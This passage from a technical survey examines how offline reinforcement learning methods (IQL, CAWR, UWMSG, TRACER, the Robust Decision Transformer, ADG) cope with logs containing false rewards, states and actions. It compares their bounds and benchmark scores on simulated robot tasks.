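A looser limit gains more from a sound critic and loses more to a misled one. With these false rewards, plain copying does best.

More generally, if every advantage estimate is within $e$ of its true value, the errors change each action's probability by at most a factor of $\exp(2\beta e)$. One factor of $\exp(\beta e)$ comes from the action's own weight and the other from $Z(s)$. An action that never appears in the log keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated advantage.

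A fixed $\beta$ doesn't limit the effect of a very large error, because the exponential keeps growing, whereas a fixed $d$ would. If an action makes up 1% of the log in some state and the limit there is 0.1, even an infinite value can't raise the action's probability above about 8%. IQL fixes $\beta$, so implementations have to cap the weights separately. Hu's experiments cap them at 100 or at 10,000, depending on the log, and the choice greatly changes how much a single false record can affect the policy. Suppose the record's action accounts for one in a thousand logged actions in a state, and all the others have weight 1. The policy then chooses that action at most 9% of the time with a cap of 100, but can choose it 91% of the time with a cap of 10,000.

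### What plain copying keeps and what it gives up

Plain copying does not use the critic. When Yang and colleagues randomly corrupted 30% of the records, it lost only 0.4% of its clean-data score on average. But it averaged only 23.7, compared with 43.6 for IQL.

The 0.4% figure also overstates how robust copying is. Copying never uses the reward or the next state, so half of the tests couldn't affect it. False states lowered its average over the three robots from 23.8 to 21.5, a loss of about 10%, while false actions happened to raise it to 25.7. These changes nearly cancel out, and both are small compared with the spread between training runs. When an adversary chose the false actions, copying scored 11.6, about half its clean score. Averaged over all four elements, the adversarial attacks lowered its score by 13.4%.

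How well copying the logged behaviour works depends mostly on the log. On logs that mix expert and middling runs, copying averaged 69.3 under random corruption, ahead of CQL at 64.2 and EDAC at 19.4 but behind IQL at about 81. With false states, it beat IQL on two of the robots, scoring 106.2 to 71.1 on Walker2d and 52.7 to 23.2 on Hopper.

Yang and colleagues credit IQL's resilience to its imitation step, because the scores fell almost to zero when they replaced it with an actor that maximises $Q$ freely. In the same tests, the scores fell less when they made the value loss symmetric, with $\tau = 0.5$, or removed it and trained $Q$ on the policy's own next action.

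### A bound on the damage

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for IQL with $\beta = 1$. It compares the policy IQL learns from clean data with the one it learns from a corrupted log of $N$ records. The second policy's expected return falls short of the first's by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}\big) \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}} .$$

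$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the network's errors in copying its weighted target policy on the clean and corrupted data, and they usually shrink as the log grows. $M$ measures coverage. Neither target policy may visit any state–action pair more than $M$ times as often as the pair appears in that policy's data. The cumulative corruption $\zeta$ is Yang and colleagues' version, which counts the error in each expected target twice and adds the logarithmic term for false states and actions.

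The second term comes from four steps:

1. The returns of the two target policies differ by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average distance between their action probabilities, taken over the states the corrupted one visits.
2. That distance is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between them (Pinsker's inequality). This is where the square root in the result comes from.
3. Coverage makes it possible to average over the logged records instead of the visited states, at the cost of a factor $M$.
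4. On each record, the exponential formula limits the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, by the same argument that gave $\exp(2\beta e)$ above.

The last step multiplies errors in the targets by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to the logged behaviour, reduces their effect. False states and actions have their full effect at any $\beta$, because they change the behaviour that the policy copies.

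The proof's most serious restriction is its assumption that IQL has the true optimal value function from the start. Each record then contributes only the error in its own target, and errors don't spread through the values. In the experiments, however, false next states did their worst damage by corrupting the values themselves. The paper justifies the assumption with its lemma on the Huber loss, but that lemma doesn't cover tampering.

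The corruption term vanishes only if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$. If a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the records have targets shifted by $z$, then $\zeta = 2\varepsilon z N$ and the term stays at order $\sqrt{\varepsilon z}$ however long the log gets. Yang and colleagues point out that this matches the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ scaling that Zhang and colleagues proved for a different offline method. The match holds only if $z$ is bounded, which it is not when an adversary can log any reward.

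The constants are also very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and perfect coverage ($M = 1$), no policy can lose more than 100, but the corruption term stays below 100 only if $\zeta/N$ is under 0.000025. In a log of 100,000 records, a single record that shifts its target by 1.25 is enough to reach that limit.

The definition of $\zeta$ is also hard to apply to continuous states, because it compares the logged action frequencies with the behaviour policy for every action in every logged state. In a log like Hopper's, a state usually occurs once, with one action, so the other actions have a frequency of zero and the ratio is infinite even without corruption. The bound explains why a moderate error in the critic should cause a moderate change in an imitating policy, but it can't predict the scores in the robot tests.

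### Limits on step size in online learning

The constrained problem has the same form as the one in trust region policy optimization, an online method from 2015. There, the reference policy is the learner's previous policy, so the limit applies to each step and the policy can still move far over many steps. Natural policy gradient, the older method behind Cayci and Eryilmaz's actor, limits its steps in a similar way.

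In 2021, Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun showed in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* that natural policy gradient tolerates an adversary who falsifies rewards and transitions in a constant share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes. If the false rewards stay within a fixed range, the method finds a policy within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best. A version that filters the data before each step also handles false rewards of any size, with a weaker guarantee of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. The guarantees require a starting policy that already reaches the states and actions that matter.

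Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits its steps more crudely, by clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, also from 2021, reports that the actor's gradients become heavier-tailed as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Clipping mainly offsets these heavy tails, and replacing it with a form of median-of-means worked about as well.

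Both papers concern online learning, where the learner keeps collecting data with its current policy. The PPO experiments also contain no false records, so they show only that limiting the step protects against extreme gradients.

### When the logged actions are poor

Staying close to the logged behaviour helps only if that behaviour is good. If two actions differ in value by 1 and $\beta = 3$, the better one gets 20 times the weight of the other. When both are equally common in the log, the policy chooses the better one 95% of the time. This falls to 17% if the better one makes up 1% of the log, and to 2% if it makes up 0.1%. Hu proves more generally that as the better action's share of the log approaches zero, the constrained policy moves arbitrarily far, in KL divergence, from the policy that the advantages alone would give.

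Raising $\beta$ to 6.9 would increase the probability of the one-in-a-thousand action to about half. But a false record that overstates an action's value by 1 would also get 1,000 times its proper weight, because the formula weights a rare excellent action and an ordinary action with an inflated value in the same way.

Hu's corruption-averse advantage-weighted regression (CAWR) is meant to keep poor logged actions from influencing the policy. "Corruption" here means accurate records of bad decisions, and the tests use clean D4RL logs. CAWR changes the actor but keeps IQL's critic, including its squared error.

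The first change concerns the imitation loss. When the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread, or outputs a single action as in Yang and colleagues' main tests, weighted imitation becomes weighted least squares on the actions. The fitted action $\mu^*(s)$ is then a weighted average of the logged ones. Let $\rho$ be the share of poor actions, $\mu^+(s)$ the action the policy would learn from the good ones alone, and $w$ the imitation weights. The bias is at most

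$$|\mu^*(s)-\mu^+(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{poor }a}\big[w\,|a-\mu^+(s)|\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{D}[w]} .$$

The bias grows with the share of poor actions and with their distance from the good ones. Suppose the good action is a torque of +0.5, the poor one is −0.5, and the good one has 20 times the weight. The policy outputs 0.45 if half the logged actions are poor and 0.19 if 90% are, although neither torque appears in the log.

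Absolute error would replace the weighted average with a weighted median, which stays at exactly 0.5 in both cases. But when 96% of the actions are poor, they outweigh the good ones and the median jumps to −0.5, while the average is −0.04. CAWR can use absolute error, the Huber loss or two new losses, Skew and Flat. With these two, a logged action has less influence the further it is from the policy's own. Flat is much like a smooth version of the capped loss, applied to actions instead of rewards.

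For losses other than squared error, Hu's general bound multiplies the share of poor actions by the loss's steepest gradient and divides by the loss's curvature. Absolute error has no curvature away from its kink, so the bound gives no finite limit for it. The Skew and Flat losses are convex only near the centre, and Hu relies on tuning to keep the actions in that region early in training.

The second change draws the actor's training records more often when their estimated advantage is high, while the critic still trains on records drawn uniformly. With exponential priorities, the advantage counts twice, through how often a record is drawn and through its imitation weight. Apart from the caps, the total weight in the "standard" version is $\exp(2A/\lambda)$, the same as doubling $\beta$. Much of the gain from resampling may therefore come from a looser constraint. Hu's theorem that resampling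 does at least as well as the original method doesn't settle this, because it compares the best possible settings of both, and resampling's options include uniform sampling.

The HalfCheetah results separate the two changes:

| Log | Plain copying | IQL, rerun by Hu | Absolute error only | Resampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 43.1 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 |
| Medium and expert, mixed | 62.0 | 62.6 | 59.1 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
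| Expert | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 |

On the mixed log, resampling adds about 30 points and absolute error adds almost nothing. The rerun of IQL scores no better than copying on this log, compared with 86.7 in the original IQL paper. This suggests that the rerun's weights were too even to have much effect. The resampling in this table also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which would correct such a problem.

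The new losses helped more in a separate test on Hopper's medium log, where Hu trained the advantages first and then held them fixed. Without resampling, squared error scored 59.1, absolute error 61.3, Skew 70.8 and Flat 76.2. With resampling, Flat gave both the best result (96.0) and the worst (30.1), depending on how Hu set the priorities.

Each of these scores is the best result from a run's 40 checkpoints, averaged over three runs. If a policy's evaluations fluctuated independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 40 would be about 11 points above their average. Reporting the best checkpoint favours unstable methods most, and someone with only a log can't tell which checkpoint is best.

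None of these tests shows how CAWR handles false records. Its losses should help against a false action far from the others. Its resampling could increase the effect of inflated values. With $\beta = 3$, a value that is too high by 1 multiplies a record's weight by about 20 under IQL, and by about 400 under CAWR if it applies the exponential twice.

### Penalties on distance, and random actions

Some methods let the actor follow the critic's gradient but penalise the distance between its action and the logged one. A simple version minimises $-\lambda' Q(s,\pi(s)) + \|\pi(s)-a\|^2$, where $\lambda'$ sets the weight of the critic. ReBRAC, one of the strongest methods that don't use a generative model, refines this idea. Unlike an actor trained by weighted imitation, this kind can choose actions between or near the logged ones if the critic gives them higher values.

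*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single action with a set of candidates, 32 by default. The training loss pulls each candidate towards the logged action, pushes it away from the other candidates, and moves it in the direction that raises $Q$. The repulsion keeps the candidates from all converging on the logged action. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much closeness to the log counts relative to value. In a large maze, too small an $\alpha$ led to a collapse late in training, and in general too large an $\alpha$ keeps the policy from improving on the log.

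They tested DriftQL on an AntMaze task and a task where a robot arm moves a cube. To degrade the logs, they changed the rule for collecting data so that 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions were uniformly random. The robot apparently carried out these actions, in which case the logs accurately record poor actions, as in Hu's tests.

DriftQL had the highest success rate on the cube task at every level. In the maze, ReBRAC led at the milder levels and DriftQL overtook it only at 40%. This is a little surprising, since on clean data DriftQL had averaged 92% over five tasks in the same maze and ReBRAC 81%.

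DriftQL's attraction term pulls the candidates towards the average logged action, just as a squared penalty does, so it isn't obvious why DriftQL should tolerate random actions better. If the random actions average zero and make up 40% of the log, that average shrinks to 0.6 times the intended action for both kinds of method. Any advantage must come from the repulsion between candidates or from the critic.

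### Heavy-tailed policies and later online training

Imitating a corrupted log can also make the policy itself heavy-tailed, as He and colleagues found in their NeurIPS 2025 paper. The policy IQL learned from clean data had nearly normal tails, with a kurtosis of about 0.3, which the paper's appendix confirms is excess kurtosis. One therefore has to add 3 to these figures before comparing them with the kurtosis that Yang and colleagues report for the targets.

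Robust IQL's policies had heavier tails than IQL's. He et al. suggest that Robust IQL makes the tails of the critic's targets lighter but the policy's tails heavier. They measured this on only one robot, and the cause remains unclear.

He and colleagues wanted to keep a heavy-tailed policy's stray actions from slowing down later online training. They started from policy expansion (PEX), which freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and PEX chooses between the proposals with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/h)$, where $h$ is a temperature. Their version, RPEX, adds a term that depends on how unlikely the proposal was:

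$$P(i) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(Q(s,a_i)/h\big) + \kappa\, w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{Q(s,a_i)-V(s)}{\pi_i(a_i|s)} .$$

RPEX limits $w_i$ to between −10,000 and 100 and uses $\kappa = 0.1$ in most tests. If an action looks worse than average and the policy it came from rarely chooses it, $w_i$ is a large negative number, so RPEX avoids the action.

If the frozen policy proposes a stray action whose value is 1.5 below the other proposal's, PEX takes it about 1% of the time at the usual setting of $1/h = 3$. If every step offered this choice, PEX would take about 11 stray actions in a 1,000-step episode. RPEX is meant to remove nearly all of them.

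In the printed formula, a large negative $w_i$ can make a "probability" negative. The paper's derivation puts both terms inside the exponential, where this can't happen, and then moves the second one outside without justification. The software must handle the negative case in some way.

In the main test, random corruption affected 30% of the offline records and then half of the online data. The scores are averages over the three robots and four elements:

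| Method used online | Starting from IQL | Starting from Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|
| None (offline score) | 44.5 | 58.4 |
| Continued training of the same policy | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| PEX | 53.5 | 66.6 |
| RPEX | 59.1 | 75.2 |

Continued training made Robust IQL's policy worse on average. He et al. report that RPEX improves on PEX by about 13.6%, but the averages in the last column of their table give 12.8%.

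Not all of this gain comes from the new term. RPEX also used a different imitation loss in the tests with false states. This loss favours actions whose $Q$ is close to $V$, and the paper's comparison shows that it helps considerably in those tests. Without them, the gain over PEX falls to about 10%. Even with the different loss, online training lowered RPEX's score on Hopper with false states from 78.3 to 73.1, though PEX's score fell much further, to 45.9.

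RPEX's performance depends mostly on its penalty for bad actions. When He and colleagues removed the penalty on Walker2d and kept only the bonus for good actions, the score fell from 92.2 to 62.1 with false next states and from 118.9 to 62.7 with false actions. The penalty depends on the critic, because $Q - V$ determines which unlikely actions count as bad. If false records have lowered the critic's estimate of a rare good action's value, RPEX suppresses that action too.

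## Weighting, repairing or replacing suspect records

A policy that stays close to the log still learns from every false record in it. Other defences try to identify the false records, then give them less weight or rewrite them. The capped loss is the simplest example, with weights of 0 and 1. Newer methods use graded weights or repairs, and they differ mainly in how they identify suspect records.

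### Weighting by uncertainty

Ye and colleagues give less weight to records that have few others like them in the log. Take a problem with a single step, where record $i$ has an input $z_i$ (its state and action) and a target $y_i$. Their critic minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{(f(z_i)-y_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\sup_{f,f'}\frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j (f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/\sigma_j^2}}\right\}.$$

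The fraction's numerator is the disagreement between two candidate critics, $f$ and $f'$, at record $i$, and its denominator is their disagreement over the whole log, plus a small constant $\lambda$. If two critics can have nearly the same values on the rest of the log and still differ widely at $z_i$, the log contains little other information about that input, and the record gets a large divisor. If the critic stores a separate value for each state–action pair, the uncertainty is about 0.1 for a pair with 100 records and near 1 for a pair with one.

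The divisors appear on both sides of the formula, so the method computes them in rounds. It starts with every $\sigma_i = 1$, recomputes them all each round, and stops once no $\sigma_i^2$ more than doubles. Ye and colleagues prove that this ends with weights within a factor of two of the ideal ones.

The uncertainty formula doesn't use the logged reward or next state. A false record therefore gets the same weight as a true record with the same state and action, and a clean but rare record is as suspect as a false one. In the 100-reward example, all the records have the same input and therefore the same weight, so the estimate stays at −0.02.

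The weights do limit leverage. In the earlier regression example, one false record with an extreme state pulled the slope from 1 to −0.95. With $\alpha$ below about 0.18 and a negligible $\lambda$, that record gets a twentieth of the weight of each accurate one, and the slope becomes −0.33, which is better but still far from 1.

### How the weights give an error of order ζ/n

Let $\hat f$ be the fitted critic, $\bar f$ the correct one, and $L$ the sum of $(\hat f(z_i)-\bar f(z_i))^2/\sigma_i^2$ over the log. Corruption shifts the target of record $i$ by $\zeta_i$, and the sizes of these shifts add up to $\zeta$. The argument then has four steps:

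1. In ordinary least squares, the shifts can add an amount of order $\zeta$ to $L$, so $\sqrt L$ is of order $\sqrt{\zeta + \ln N}$. Here $N$ measures how many different critics the learner can choose from.
2. With the weights, the definition of $\sigma_i^2$ ensures that $|\hat f(z_i)-\bar f(z_i)|/\sigma_i^2$ is at most $2\alpha\sqrt{\lambda+L}$. The shifts then add at most order $\alpha\zeta\sqrt{\lambda + L}$.
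3. Solving for $L$ gives $\sqrt L$ of order $\alpha\zeta + \sqrt{\ln N}$. Setting $\alpha = \sqrt{\ln N}/\zeta$ makes the two parts equal, so corruption no longer changes the order of the fitting error.
4. Down-weighting records also throws away information, which raises the uncertainty. The algorithm is pessimistic and subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from its value estimates. Where the records keep their full weight, the penalty shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Where they don't, it shrinks as $1/(\alpha n)$, which is proportional to $\zeta/n$.

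For $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the policy falls short of the best one by at most about

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{C n}} + \frac{\zeta}{C n},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $C$ measures how well the log explores the possible inputs, and is at best of order $1/d$ for a linear critic with $d$ features. Ye and colleagues also prove that the second term has the best possible order in the linear case. If 10,000 trajectories have a cumulative corruption of 100, then $\zeta/n$ is 0.01. Without the weights, the same reasoning gives $\sqrt{\zeta/n}$, or 0.1.

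Unlike the bound for Robust-TD, this one grows with the size of the errors, so a single enormous false reward can make it useless. In the 100-record example, the two false rewards shift their targets by 51 each, so $\zeta/n = 1.02$, exactly the error in the critic's estimate.

The theory also sets $\alpha$ from $\zeta$, which a user normally doesn't know. If the user guesses $\zeta$ too low, the records that can do damage keep too much weight. A guess that is too high makes the penalty as large as if the corruption were that bad. Ye and colleagues tune $\alpha$ in their experiments and also suggest making it proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which preserves the clean-data rate as long as $\zeta$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$.

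### Ten critics in place of the formula

Finding the largest disagreement between any two neural networks is impractical, so the version used in practice, UWMSG, trains ten critics instead. When the standard deviation of their estimates for a record exceeds 1, UWMSG divides that record's squared error by it. (The formula in the paper's main text omits $\alpha$.) With all weights set to 1, UWMSG reduces to MSG, the pessimistic ensemble method described earlier.

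Ye and colleagues tested both on the three simulated robots, with random and adversarial attacks on the rewards and on the dynamics. UWMSG's average return was 2212.8, compared with 1083.6 for MSG and 630.0 for EDAC. HalfCheetah dominates these averages because they use raw returns and its returns are the highest. Two of the twelve tests, both on HalfCheetah, account for more than half of the gain over MSG. On Hopper, the gain is 29%.

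UWMSG performed unevenly in later tests. With 30% of the rewards replaced by random numbers, it averaged 52.8 on the normalised scale, compared with 20.3 for MSG. With random noise in the next states, which its theory also covers, it averaged 3.1, compared with 7.2 for MSG.

### TRACER

These later scores come from *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own method, TRACER, builds on Robust IQL and keeps its Huber loss, its quantile over an ensemble and its weighted imitation. However, each TRACER critic outputs quantiles of the distribution of possible returns for a record, instead of a single value.

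In Bayesian terms, this distribution is the unknown and the logged elements are evidence about it. Three extra networks work backwards from a sampled return. One predicts the logged action from the return and the other elements, another the reward, and the third the state. Each outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The training loss then has two parts:

- The predictions should match the logged action, reward and state, after allowing for the predicted standard deviation.
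- When a predicted element replaces the logged one as an input to the critic, the distribution of returns should barely change.

The next state is an input to the action network and part of the critic's usual target, but no network predicts it. The distributions behind a corrupted log are unknown, so the derivation swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence. As a result, it does not give an exact Bayesian posterior.

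TRACER then measures the entropy $\mathcal H$ of each record's return distribution and multiplies these losses by $1/\exp(\mathcal H)$. For a uniform distribution, $\exp(\mathcal H)$ is simply its width, so doubling the spread of the returns halves the record's weight. (TRACER also rescales the entropies within each batch, which changes the exact ratio.)

To check that entropy separates false records from clean ones, the experimenters drew 500 batches every 50 epochs, each with 32 false and 32 clean records, and measured the share of batches in which the false records had the higher average entropy. This share fluctuated but rose during training. False records tended to have higher entropy even when TRACER didn't use the weights.

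Comparing averages is much easier than judging single records, though. Suppose the entropies are independent and normally distributed, and false records average half a standard deviation higher than clean ones. The false records would then have the higher average entropy in about 98% of the batches, but a single false record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only about 64% of the time.

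Accurate data can also produce high entropy. If an action has variable results, like a message that occasionally prompts a long hike, an accurate critic assigns it a wide distribution of returns, so TRACER reduces its weight. The robot simulators have almost no randomness of this kind, so the tests don't measure how often this would happen elsewhere. Also, not every false record raises the entropy, an objection Xu and Chen make to uncertainty-based methods in general.

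The table gives average scores over the three robots, all with 30% corruption of the medium-replay logs:

| Method | One element, random | One element, adversarial | All four elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 23.7 | 20.5 | 16.0 |
| MSG | 17.0 | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| UWMSG | 27.5 | 17.5 | 7.1 |
| IQL | 43.6 | 33.1 | 18.3 |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 56.2 | 20.3 |
| TRACER | 61.1 | 58.1 | 24.5 |

TRACER scores only one or two points higher than Robust IQL when errors affect one element of the records, but 4.3 points higher, or about 21%, when they affect all four. If the four sets of false elements are drawn independently, about 76% of the records in the four-element test contain at least one error, so low scores are expected. UWMSG's weights don't help at all in that test, and it does worse than plain copying.

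Xu and Chen's flat-minimum optimiser does not need to identify false records. Applied only to IQL's $V$, it raised the average score from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. Half of these tests corrupted only the states and the other half states, actions and rewards, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. Xu and Chen also chose the optimiser's main setting separately for each robot and type of attack.

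### The Robust Decision Transformer

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, drop the critic. They start from Decision Transformer, the sequence model that beat Robust IQL on Walker2d with false states. Besides recent states and actions, the model uses the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from a step to the end of its trajectory. It doesn't train on targets built from estimated values, so the error from a false next state can't spread through such targets. A false reward of −50 still lowers the return-to-go by 50 at its own step and at every earlier step.

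Their Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) predicts rewards as well as actions, and adds three defences:

1. **Embedding dropout.** During training, it randomly sets 10% to 30% of the model's internal features for each input to zero, so that the prediction can't depend too heavily on any one of them.
2. **Error-based weights.** A logged action or reward that the model predicts with error $\delta$ gets the weight $\exp(-\beta\delta^2)$. With $\beta = 1$, an error of 1 gives a weight of 0.37 and an error of 2 gives 0.02. This is a smooth relative of the capped loss.
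3. **Iterative correction.** If the error is far above the average, RDT permanently replaces the logged action or reward with its own prediction. It then recalculates the returns-to-go. It doesn't correct states, which have too many dimensions to predict reliably.

"Far above" means above a cut-off of about 5, apparently measured in standard deviations. If so, the rule can flag at most one record in 26 at a time, because no more than that can lie five standard deviations above the mean in any distribution. With 30% of the actions false, it could flag them all only in stages, if at all. The paper's printed condition, however, multiplies the cut-off by the standard deviation, which makes it far easier to exceed when errors are small. The experiments may have used this version, since the corrected actions ended up very close to the true ones.

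RDT treats a clean action as suspect when the model's prediction error for it is large. If a state's log contains many mediocre actions and one excellent one, the excellent one can have the largest error. Conditioning on the return-to-go reduces this risk somewhat, because the model can learn that a high return goes with a different action. Without enough examples, however, RDT could replace the best action in the log with an ordinary one for the rest of training.

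The tests used small logs: 10% of the trajectories for the three robots, 1% for Adroit (a simulated robot hand), and the full but small logs for the kitchen robot. With one element corrupted at a rate of 30%, the average scores were:

| Method | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Decision Transformer | 57.8 | 54.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Plain copying with error-based weights | 33.7 | 27.7 |
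| Plain copying | 31.1 | 25.5 |
| Robust IQL | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| UWMSG | 3.5 | 4.4 |

The undefended Decision Transformer beats Robust IQL by a wide margin, so much of RDT's lead comes from something other than its defences. To test how much the network contributes, Xu and colleagues used the same transformer for the policies in Robust IQL and UWMSG. Robust IQL improved considerably, especially on the robot hand, but UWMSG didn't, and neither overtook RDT. Learning a usable critic from so little data may be the harder problem.

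These tests also corrupt states in a way that harms critics more. They store each trajectory as one sequence, so a false state appears in two consecutive records, as the next state in the first and the state in the second. If 30% of the states are false, about 51% of the records used by a one-step method contain at least one false state.

### Repairing the log with a diffusion model

States are the part that RDT leaves uncorrected. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, repair them with diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. Such a model learns to remove noise. Training takes a clean sample $x$, mixes it with standard normal noise $\eta$,

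$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar a_k}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar a_k}\,\eta,$$

and teaches a network to predict $\eta$ from $x^k$. As $k$ increases, $\bar a_k$ falls towards zero and the noise takes over.

A corrupted log has no known clean samples to start from, and a network trained on all of it in the usual way soon learns the false records as well. ADG avoids this by training its first model only at noise levels above a minimum $k_a$. With enough added noise, sound and false records look nearly the same, so the errors already in the data hardly matter.

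The proof measures this with the KL divergence between the noised versions of a clean value and a false one. If the original error is normal with a standard deviation of $\iota$, the divergence per number is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\log f + \tfrac1f - 1\Big], \qquad f = 1 + \frac{\iota^2\,\bar a_k}{1-\bar a_k}.$$

For $\iota = 1$, the difference is 0.097 at $\bar a_k = 0.5$ and 0.0027 at $\bar a_k = 0.1$. For any bounded $\iota$, enough added noise makes the difference arbitrarily small. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that the model then learns well enough. A very large error would require so much added noise that little of the record would remain.

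The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. The first model looks at a short stretch of trajectory and estimates the noise in its middle step. For a sound step, this estimate should contain only the model's own error.
2. ADG rescales the squared size of these estimates to between 0 and 1 and marks steps above a threshold as false. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 both worked well.
3. A second, ordinary diffusion model trains on the steps that passed, ignoring any marked neighbours in its loss.
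4. The second model removes noise from the marked steps, and any offline method can then train on the repaired log.

The detector works best at the lowest noise level it was trained on, so the choice of that minimum matters. Of the three minimums tested, the detector missed the fewest false steps with the middle one. A single model doing both jobs performed worse than two separate models.

The rescaling in step 2 could work poorly with extreme outliers. If it scales scores by the range from smallest to largest, one extreme value may push all the moderate errors below the threshold. The main tests wouldn't reveal this because their noise in states and actions stays within one standard deviation, though Liu and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise and other scales. The method could also flag a rare but real movement as an error, since the model was trained on few like it, and the repair would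 make it look more typical.

Repairing false steps can work better than deleting them. Liu and colleagues tried deleting exactly the false steps, which requires labels that a real user wouldn't have. The learners still didn't fully recover, particularly on small logs, and the sequence models failed on trajectories with gaps. Repairing the steps with ADG worked about as well as this perfect filter for one-step methods and much better for sequence models.

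### Scores with and without repair

Liu and colleagues ran five learners on the original and repaired versions of the same corrupted logs. The table gives averages over twelve tasks, which include the robots at both full and 10% size:

| Learner | States, random | States, actions and rewards, random | States, adversarial | States, actions and rewards, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
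| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repairing the log raises every average score, and the best result in each column comes from a sequence model trained on a repaired log. The best actor-critic scores are between 37.0 and 42.0. Repair can still lower the score on an individual task. With adversarial false states, RDT's score on a hammering task fell from 116.6 to 93.4.

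The paper presents repair as a substitute for a robust learner. This holds for IQL in every column, but not for Decision Transformer when random noise affects states, actions and rewards together. In that case, Decision Transformer scored 41.0 with repair, well below the 51.8 that RDT reached without it.

Robust IQL's large lead over IQL in the earlier tests disappears here, and without repair it leads in only one column. Log size can't fully explain this, because Robust IQL also trailed on the full robot logs with random false states, averaging 22.7 against 28.1 for IQL and 42.1 for Decision Transformer. The trajectory-based corruption probably contributes, since it falsifies states and next states together. None of the three papers compares TRACER with RDT or ADG, so it is unclear how TRACER would rank on these logs.

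More recent work applies similar ideas to imitation learning, where the log contains demonstrations and there is no critic. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) filters out suspect data and restores it. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) weights each record by how clearly its action can be identified from what happened afterwards. Under combined corruption, success rates with these weights fell by 6.8 percentage points on LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and by 9.8 on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks. With ordinary training on the same demonstrations, they fell by 12.9 and 17.8 points.

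This criterion treats rare records differently from the others. It should give more weight to a rare action with a distinctive result, but it may give less to an accurately logged routine action whose result resembles those of many other actions.

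## What no defence can guarantee

Better weights or repairs might recover more from a corrupted log, but no method can undo all of the damage. Zhang and colleagues proved a lower limit on the unavoidable damage for a class of problems called linear Markov decision processes.

An episode in such a problem lasts $H$ steps, without discounting. A list of $d$ known numbers, the features $\phi(s,a)$, describes each state–action pair. The expected reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in these features:

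$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta, \qquad P(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s').$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\theta$ or $\mu$. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's expected total reward exceeds $H$. Values are also linear in the features, so the critic needs only $d$ weights for each step. A problem with few states and actions fits this form if each state-action pair gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, which makes $d$ the number of pairs.

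If an adversary can choose a share ε of the records and replace them, then for every learning method there is a problem in which the learned policy can fall short of the best one by at least order $dH\varepsilon$. The probability of this shortfall doesn't shrink as the log grows. The adversary only has to change rewards. The limit holds even if the learner can decide beforehand how often each state-action pair appears in the log.

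### All the evidence on one pair

Suppose a log has 10,000 records spread evenly over 100 state–action pairs. An adversary with a budget of 1% can then change all 100 records of one pair. The proof uses two worlds in which an agent can walk to a place and stay there, collecting the same expected reward at every remaining step:

- In world A, staying at place X pays 1 half the time, and nothing else pays.
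- In world B, X pays the same, but staying at place Y pays 1 every time. The adversary changes all 100 of Y's logged rewards to 0.

In both logs, X is rewarded half the time and Y never is. A learner loses 0.5 per step if it chooses X in world B or Y in world A. Choosing between them at random loses 0.25 per step in either world, and no learner can do better than that in both.

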